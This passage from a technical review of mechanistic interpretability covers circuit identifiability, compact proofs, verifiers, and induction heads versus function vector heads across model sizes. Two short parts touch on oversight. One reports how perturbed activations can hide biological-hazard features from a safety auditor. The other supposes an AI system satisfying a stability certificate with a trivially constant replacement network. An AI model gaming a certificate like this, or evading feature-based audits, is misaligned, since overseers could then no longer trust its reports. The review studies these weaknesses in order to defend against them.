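The assumptions depend on the method. For example, someone who attributes a behaviour to features from a sparse autoencoder assumes that these are the model's own features. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Two researchers who used autoencoders of different sizes might therefore attribute the same behaviour to different features.

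None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu read had a section on such assumptions. In their follow-up, two coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details, and they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but few authors would list them in an abstract.

Researchers need to test their assumptions with experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to specify the operation a component performs and derive from it which other quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage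 to the region. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so an experimenter who relied on it alone would misjudge what the region does.

More data cannot distinguish two algorithms that predict the same results for every available intervention. The information distance D\* in He and colleagues' certificates stays at zero in that case. A new type of intervention can make D\* positive, as removing the subtracted unit did in the toy network after every swap had failed to.

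### When several circuits count as one

Experimenters can also reply that some of the rivals are not really different. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set with a natural mixture. They ran a standard search program three times for each model and token set, which produced 75 circuits.

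The circuits looked specialised because they had different connections for different bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But a circuit found with one band generally worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits, which means that much of the variation came from the search. Makou and colleagues conclude that the program samples from a class of interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure is not enough to show a different mechanism.

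A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore checked their tests on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. However, the tests did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or within a component.

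The results also depended heavily on how the circuits were evaluated. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit. Doing this, rather than keeping only the connections the search had selected, raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

This result makes the large counts from the XOR networks less worrying, because many of those circuits may also be interchangeable. The problem remains, though, because we may be unable to tell which algorithm interchangeable circuits run, even if they all run the same one. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept several explanations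 that agree on the cases that matter.

### Whether a proof picks out one mechanism

Proving how well a network performs does not identify a unique mechanism either. Running the XOR network on its four noise-free inputs proves that it gets them all right, but this proof is compatible with every interpretation that Méloux and colleagues found. Requiring a short proof does not always help, because both explanations of the toy network allow a one-line proof.

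The proofs about permutations are more informative than a bare accuracy figure because they compare each network with an idealised one that follows the explanation exactly. A high bound, which the program calculates from the two networks' weights and activations, shows that their scores are close on most inputs. A rival explanation then has to describe nearly the same arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues describe that arithmetic both as the sum over mismatched positions and as a boundary in the space of matrices that separates the identity matrix from the matrices for all wrong answers. The two formulas are algebraically equal, so no proof or experiment could favour one of them. It seems reasonable to call them two descriptions of one mechanism.

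When two explanations differ, ruling one out requires a statement that is true under one and false under the other. Without its subtracted unit, the toy network returns a + |a − b|. This result can be proved in one line, and it rules out any explanation in which that unit does nothing. Running the network once without the unit, with a = 5 and b = 2, rules out those explanations just as well.

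## Whether proofs can reach the networks people use

The compact proofs described so far concern networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer, while a language model may have dozens of layers. Any short description of a layer leaves something out. In practice, the errors from these omissions mostly cancel across layers, but someone writing a proof has to assume that they add up unless they can show otherwise. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this problem *compounding structureless error* and treats it as the main obstacle to larger proofs.

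### How small errors grow

Suppose a network has 48 layers, and a researcher can describe each layer's contribution to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival to within 1 logit. If all the errors have the same sign, they could add up to 48. If each error is independently +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about √48, or 7. A lead of 25 would then almost certainly be safe, but a proof has to cover the worst case, so the researcher can't certify any lead below 48.

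This sum assumes that each layer passes on earlier errors unchanged, but real layers can enlarge or shrink them. If every layer enlarges them by 10%, the worst case rises to about 960 and the typical total to about 210. If every layer shrinks them by 10%, even the worst case stays below 10. A layer may also double errors in one direction and shrink them in all others. A researcher who cannot show which directions the errors take must allow for doubling at every layer, and the bound becomes 2⁴⁸ − 1, or about 280 trillion, even if the real errors hardly grow.

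Gross and colleagues faced a version of this problem within a single layer. In their network for finding the largest of four numbers, the matrix of attention scores is the product of four other matrices. They removed the main patterns from each of the four and then had to bound how much the remainder could change the difference between two tokens' scores. The table gives the results for one network. For comparison, increasing a token's size by 1 adds about 7 to its score in the same units.

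| Way of bounding the remainder | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Use the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply these four numbers | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix's entries, and multiply these | 2,732 |

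The last three methods avoid multiplying out the matrices, as a shorter proof must. The true remainder is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers, but a proof that only bounds it at 43 has to allow for it outweighing a gap of six, and one that bounds it at 2,732 has to allow for it outweighing the whole range from 0 to 63. Across the 151 networks, switching to the method that gave 97 here reduced the average certified accuracy from 0.675 to 0.316.

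The remaining matrices looked like noise, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. The Alignment Research Center avoids this problem by assuming that the remaining matrices are unrelated, so its estimates lack the guarantee that a proof gives.

### An MLP that adds up rectangles

The network for finding the largest number had no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP with 512 units inside a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. The transformer gives both inputs equal attention, so the MLP receives the midpoint of their positions on a circle, as in the pizza mechanism. Earlier researchers had found what such an MLP does by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues wanted to derive this from the weights.

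As in the modular-addition networks that He, Wang and colleagues studied, almost every unit has one main frequency and an output phase twice its input phase φ. Let s be the midpoint's angle and t the angle of a candidate answer. Apart from its scale, the unit's contribution to the candidate's score is ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the units is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. The exact area is

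∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

where φ runs from −π to π. Since s is half the angle that represents a + b, the score is highest when the candidate is the correct sum.

This account makes a short proof possible. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to the unit's phase. One pass through the units adds up these errors, and the total is a valid bound for every pair of inputs and every candidate. For the network's four main frequencies, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the exact area. The true errors were 3% to 5%. (These figures are for the |x|/2 part of the rectifier. The other part, x/2, is linear and easy to summarise exactly.)

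The bounds are more than ten times too large because they don't account for errors that cancel. The rectangles count too much area where the phases are crowded and too little where they are sparse, so neighbouring errors partly offset each other. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect with little computation.

The account also left out a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, that is present in most units, and the bounds did not reveal this omission. Without the second frequency, the signal should fade when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as in any pizza network. A formula in which the signal does not fade this way explains 98% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 86% for one in which it does. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to the second frequency, which helps the right answer when the main signal fades.

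They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In those 100 networks, 82% of the frequencies had true errors below 10%. For these frequencies, the median error bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The method therefore transfers to other networks, but only where the weights have the expected pattern.

### Circuits that hold throughout a region

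Programs called *verifiers* can already bound a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They commonly do this by computing, layer by layer, a set that contains all the possible activations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits in image-recognition networks. They joined the network to a copy that contained only the circuit, and had the verifier check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

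Their method offers three kinds of guarantee:

- *Input robustness* means that the circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one, while the rest of the network is fixed at constant values.
- *Patching robustness* means that the circuit stays within the tolerance on given inputs when the rest of the network takes any values that inputs from a region could produce.
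- *Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses.

Patching robustness is a pessimal (worst-case) ablation limited to a region. Miller and colleagues object that a circuit's score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the removed parts. Patching robustness partly answers this objection because its guarantee covers a range of replacements.

To test input robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared circuits they found using a verifier with circuits the same search found using sampled inputs. They found 100 of each kind for each dataset.

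| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

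All the certified circuits were necessarily robust, because the search removes a part only if the remaining circuit passes verification. Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the sampled images but failed on slightly different ones, although adding a few units or filters would usually have prevented this. However, the sampled search took less than a second, and the guarantees for the certified circuits cover only images close to the chosen ones.

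Hadad and colleagues explain the four senses of minimality with a network that combines six units by XOR. The units output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, so the network returns x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one unit | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units | Units 2 and 4 |
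| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no other circuit is smaller | Unit 1 |

Unit 1 returns x₂ directly, while units 2 and 4 return it by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither has unnecessary parts. So even a proof that a circuit is subset-minimal doesn't establish which of the two is responsible for the behaviour.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

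Finding small circuits is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse problems such as finding a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole MLP on one input. They prove that many versions are *NP-hard*, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The difficulty remains even if the search is restricted to shallow networks, or if an approximate answer is accepted. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input can make the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then involves searching for an input on which it fails.

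Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A researcher lists the units in some order and looks for a point where the units so far form a working circuit, but removing the last one breaks it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point among a million units in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary units, as the first row of the XOR example does.

These theorems are about the worst case, and training may produce networks that are easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is relevant in practice, because existing search methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. This is some evidence, but poor search methods could cause the same problems on networks that are easy to analyse.

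### Replacement networks for language models

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought verifiers to language models. They checked two kinds of replacement network: sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream, and transcoders, which imitate the MLP in one layer. Let M be the MLP, T its transcoder and H a set of possible inputs to both. The transcoder is *δ-equivalent* to the MLP on H if

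|M(h)_i − T(h)_i| ≤ δ

for every h in H and every coordinate i of the output. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is with h itself instead of M(h).

Each set H comes from paraphrases of one sentence. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a dictionary synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before a target word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations at the target word for each paraphrase, then took the smallest box that contained them all.

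They first attacked the replacement networks by searching these boxes for activations that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible. With GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, about 11 of the 20 remained in an average layer when the box came from minor paraphrases, and about 5 when it came from major ones. With Gemma 2 2B's, about 17 and 14 remained. In their most striking example, the sentence is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and replacing "someone" with "somebody" is a permitted change. The search found a point within the box where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight.

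A safety auditor who relied on those features would miss the danger, but the example is weaker than it looks. The box also contains combinations of values that no paraphrase produced, and the search could have chosen one of them, so changing "someone" to "somebody" might leave the biological features in place. The language model itself, GPT-2, also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of minor paraphrases, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model.

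The certified bounds are firmer evidence. For each sentence and layer, a verifier proves that some δ is valid, and an attack searches for the largest real discrepancy, so the smallest valid δ lies between the two. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified δ for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the perturbations change the residual stream. Both limits rose in later layers, so the real discrepancies grow with depth, and loose bounds from the verifier can only partly explain the rise in certified δ. Ladner and Althoff saw the same growth in the other models, which had one to three billion parameters.

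They then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the certified bound by about 90%, but they could still guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the original top 20 features. A feature counted as retained only if fewer than 20 other features had highest possible values that matched or exceeded its lowest possible value. No single input is likely to produce all these extremes at once, so the true number may be higher. Bounding the four matrices separately caused the same looseness.

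The verifier also checks each layer separately. Its boxes come from recorded activations, so the proofs do not follow a paraphrase from the input through the earlier layers. Joining them into a proof about the whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them loosens the bounds, which grow faster than the boxes. In a separate test at that layer, with the original autoencoder, increasing a box's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the median bound from 11 to 320. Running time is a smaller problem, since a typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

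### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, which removes much of the work of finding them. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to put their proofs into Lean. The Lean proofs cover the steps the two researchers added to an existing verifier, but not the verifier itself, which runs as ordinary numerical software.

That division matters for compact proofs too, because the record of running the program C on a network's weights makes up nearly all of their length, and the general argument Q adds little. Even if an AI system wrote Q in an afternoon, checking the proof for a given network would take as much computation as before.

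An AI system could shorten proofs by inventing a better C. It might try many thousands of strategies where Gross and colleagues tried 102, or notice a pattern as useful as the rectangles in the modular-addition network. Some of the looseness in current bounds probably reflects the limits of the people who wrote them, and a longer automated search should reduce it. But some networks may have no short proof to find. If the leftovers in a network cancel for no describable reason, the shortest proof may have to multiply everything out. Computer scientists also widely believe that some true statements of the form "no input makes this network fail" have no short proof. A single input can prove that a network fails, but proving that it never fails may require going through an enormous number of cases. Nobody knows how often trained networks lack short proofs.

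As Ladner and Althoff suggest, developers could instead retrain parts of a language model to make it more robust, so that tighter bounds become provable. The proof would then apply to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

AI-written proofs also need a precise statement to prove. When the task is finding the largest of four numbers, the score and the set of inputs are obvious. Nobody has a formula for which answers are harmful or which rewordings preserve a sentence's meaning, and a box around the activations of dictionary synonyms only crudely approximates the set of such rewordings. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its premises, but people still have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network in which the same harmless features are always active would have perfectly stable features,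 whatever the model was doing. An AI system asked only to certify stability could build such a network and prove that its features are stable, which is why they also require δ-equivalence.

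## Induction heads: a causal claim from small models retested in larger ones

Short proofs do not yet cover whole language models, so researchers who find a mechanism in a small model have to experiment to learn whether larger models use it too. The best-studied case is probably the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Soon afterwards, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers as well.

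### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", and has just read "urs" for the second time. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "leys":

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The first "leys" then has a record that "urs" came before it.
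2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records. The record at the first "leys" matches "urs", so the head attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies "leys" from there, which raises its logit.

This method needs two layers because a head's attention to a position depends on the residual stream there. Before the first attention layer runs, the residual stream at "leys" has no information about "urs".

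The method works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues could define induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. They check whether the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and raises that token's logit (copying). This definition doesn't specify how the head does this. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of another mechanism that produces the same behaviour, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

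Olsson and colleagues also published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which tested the steps in two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. So even in a two-layer model, these rules did not account for about a quarter of the induction head's contribution.

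### Six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The *loss* on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and their score is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

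They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They made six arguments:

- In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same short stretch of training in which the score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4.
- When they changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly, one-layer models also improved sharply, and deeper models improved earlier than before.
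- Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the score.
- Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test also help with translation or match abstract patterns. One put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category when the prompt labelled pairs such as "purple snake".
- The circuit in small models, which they could read from the weights, ought to improve predictions late in a text, and could in principle match similar tokens as well as identical ones.
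- All these measurements look alike in small and large models.

They then graded their own evidence, which few papers in the field do.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

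The grades fall mainly because the ablation evidence weakens. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the score came from induction heads. With MLPs the results are harder to interpret, since removing a head can disrupt an MLP simply by changing its usual input. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the model does, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes more compute.

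### The argument from continuity

For large models, then, the claim rests heavily on the sixth argument. Olsson and colleagues ask at what size the mechanism would change, if it does, and why none of their measurements shows a sign of the change. The rival explanation they find most compelling is that the sudden improvement marks the point at which training produces many kinds of heads that use the output of earlier heads, with induction heads being only one kind. A larger model has room for many more of these combinations. If they all form at once, others could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The training curves would look the same in either case, so plotting them for more model sizes could not show which explanation is right.

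The continuity across model sizes is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. The score is about 0.4 in models of nearly every size, although larger models predict every part of a text better. They gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so by token 50 they have already made the easier improvements. Reducing a lower loss by the same 0.4 is probably harder and may take other mechanisms. The evidence on timing is also weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had about 15 snapshots of each one's training, compared with 200 for each small model.

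### What the theorems cover

Theorists have studied a cleaner version of the task, in which a network has to output whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the final token. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example "baebcabebdea", for which the answer is "b".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for sequences of length n only if

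h × m × p ≥ cn,

where h is the number of heads, m the width of the vectors, p the number of bits of precision and c a constant. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, with precision that grows like log n.

The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice can send one message but does not know which bit Bob wants, so the message needs at least k bits. The problem can be written as a sequence in which a marker precedes each of Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark for the bit Bob wants and a 0 for the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A transformer that solves the task will output the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average of terms that each depend on a single token and its position. Alice can therefore compute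 her bits' part of the average without knowing Bob's markers, and send it in about mp bits per head. Bob adds the markers' part and computes the transformer's output. Alice's message is about hmp bits long in total, so hmp cannot be much smaller than k.

The theorem describes how model size must grow, but its bound is too low to constrain models of the size Olsson and colleagues used. Their small models had 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, hmp is about 147,000, while the minimum required by the proof is no more than about 4,000. A one-layer model of that size might therefore be able to do the task in some other way, and the evidence that one-layer models do not learn to do it comes from training them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result, proving that two layers are enough to match on the last k tokens, for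 any k.

A separate theorem, proved by Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, concerns training on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence. A model can estimate these probabilities by averaging over the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, which is what an induction head does. The theorem shows that gradient descent finds this solution. Early in training, the gradient pulls the first layer's attention towards an earlier token more strongly the more that token reveals about the current one, and the immediate predecessor reveals the most. For example, if there are two symbols and each token repeats the last one 90% of the time, their formula gives pulls of 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 towards the tokens one, two and three places back. The first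 layer therefore becomes a previous-token head, and the second layer then learns to match tokens against its output.

Nichani and colleagues prove this for a reduced model. They first trained two-layer transformers without MLPs and saw that most weights stayed small. In the proof, they fix those weights at zero and train only two matrices, one after the other, on the exact average loss. They also assume that the sequences are long compared with the number of symbols.

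Both theorems concern tasks that consist entirely of completing repeated patterns. In ordinary text, a model can also improve its predictions by picking up the topic, style and facts of a passage. The theorems make it less surprising that induction heads appear in large models, but they don't show how much of the improvement from context those heads account for.

### A second kind of head

If a prompt reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", the model cannot get "Nairobi" by copying, because the word is not in the prompt. Researchers have found other heads, called *function vector heads*, that help with such tasks. Their outputs contain a compact representation of the task, here "name the capital". Adding this representation to the model's activations often makes it do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. To score a head, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt's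 examples, replace the head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measure how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of each model's heads with their averages, then measured its accuracy on 19 tasks. Each prompt gave the model ten examples of a task and a new case. Repeating a mechanistic test like this in models larger than those behind the original claim is a *larger-model evaluation*. If the test covers several model sizes, it is also a *scaling analysis*, which can reveal a trend across sizes.

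The highest-scoring heads in the two groups hardly overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But in most models the best function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, so removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes many function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

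Without this rule, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. With it, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally.

Under this rule, a head that both copies tokens and carries a task representation counts as a function vector head and is spared, so the test cannot show how much its copying contributes. The test shows only that *pure* induction heads matter little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

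### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with earlier work to the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between two positions. By that measure, removing induction heads still had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, removing either kind had about the same effect as removing random heads. The original claim was about the loss difference, but many readers took it to be about learning a task from examples.

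A later experiment helps to explain why the two measures disagree. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter, 36-layer design. Function vector heads again mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads for the loss difference. They also plotted how much each ablation raised the loss at each position. After the first few tokens, the increase was roughly constant when they removed function vector heads, but grew along the text when they removed induction heads.

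The loss difference compares loss at two positions, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. If removing some heads adds 0.3 to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, the difference does not change. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, with 9% of heads removed, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, even late in the text. The loss difference therefore makes function vector heads look less important to prediction than they are.

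The kind of task also matters. Before Yin and Steinhardt's study, Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and found large drops in few-shot accuracy (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024). The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, on tasks where guessing would score 50%. In the fourth column, the heads remain but cannot attend to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one.

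| Task | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a repetition (Q A Q A) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Spot a recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Spot a nested pattern (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Spot a pairing of word categories | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone, and Yin and Steinhardt suspect that some of the effect came from heads that also carry function vectors. That may explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of head overlapped little at the top of the rankings in Yin and Steinhardt's models, and Crosbie and Shutova removed only the top 1% or 3%. The tasks probably explain some of the difference too. Every answer in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks is one of two labels, "Foo" or "Bar", that already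 appear in the prompt, so a head can solve the problem by finding a similar example and copying its label, which would not work for naming a country's capital when the answer is not in the prompt.

### Changing what the model learns to copy

Removing heads from a finished model does not show whether the model needed them during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but found no induction heads that had started out with high function vector scores. They suggest that induction heads may help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

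Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by making copying less rewarding. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair, almost a third of all tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. In a shorter control run, leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely reduced this accuracy.

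Yet the model that copied less did about as well as the normal model on 34 tasks whose answers cannot be worked out by copying alone, with 19.5% accuracy against 20.6%. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying a label that appeared in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the model that copied less scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. The two models acquired the ability at about the same time. The usual loss difference got worse over training in the model that copied less, so it is a poor guide to this kind of learning.

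These results count against the idea that a sharp rise in copying has to come first. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be true, because the altered training still produced some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison used one random seed, but a run with a second seed at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (September 2025), mixing short copying exercises (20 random tokens followed by the same 20) into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot results did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple word tasks.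 It also had earlier and stronger induction peaks, so the exercises had not clearly strengthened the induction mechanism at that size.

Sabry and Belz found a larger role for induction heads than Yin and Steinhardt did. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer cut the score on the word tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for random heads. In the models trained with copying exercises, the score fell by between 8.7% and 14.5%, which suggests that these models had more backup heads. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from the ablations, so losing those heads may explain part of the drop. The measurements were also noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

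### What size changed

The narrow claim has held up well. Heads that pass the prefix-matching test appear in models of every size tested, and removing them makes the models worse at continuing repeated patterns, but other components also contribute. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit a model got from copying. The rest depended on other heads in the same group, each of which did almost nothing alone. The group's role was similar in six models up to Pythia-2.8B. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that, in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head did at least as much damage as removing the head itself.

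The broad claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has held up less well. Much of that is due to the change of metric, which would have mattered at any model size. But size also affected the results for few-shot accuracy. Among the seven Pythia models, which share their training data and method, the gap in importance between induction heads and function vector heads widened as the models grew. Induction scores were similar throughout, so the larger models had not lost their induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the 70-million-parameter model may have been too small to form proper function vector heads. If so, the two kinds of head mattered equally in that model because function vector heads had barely developed, and a researcher who studied only that model would have had little chance of noticing this.

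The way a model is trained can also shift the balance between induction heads and function vector heads. Kapl and colleagues trained one of their 3-billion-parameter models by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating blocks of them. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Its few-shot performance depended more on induction heads than that of an ordinary model with the same final design, although function vector heads still mattered more in both models.

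The largest model in which Yin and Steinhardt separated the two kinds of head has 7 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest in the original study. Crosbie and Shutova tested models with up to 20 billion parameters but did not separate the two kinds. They also describe an earlier study in which researchers could remove up to 70% of the attention heads from a 66-billion-parameter model with little loss of performance. The heads that mattered in that model partly overlapped with those that scored highly on prefix matching, but the study did not test the effect of removing the induction heads.

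## Circuits and arithmetic methods compared across model sizes

A simple test on random tokens finds induction heads in any model, but most mechanisms have no such test, so researchers have to trace them again in each model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues did this for Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

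### Choosing a letter in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four answers labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the model had to find the right answer and then give its letter. The researchers examined only how the model finds the letter.

They first calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. Together, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the activations of these 45 components into a run on a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on the original question.

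The heads fell into four rough types:

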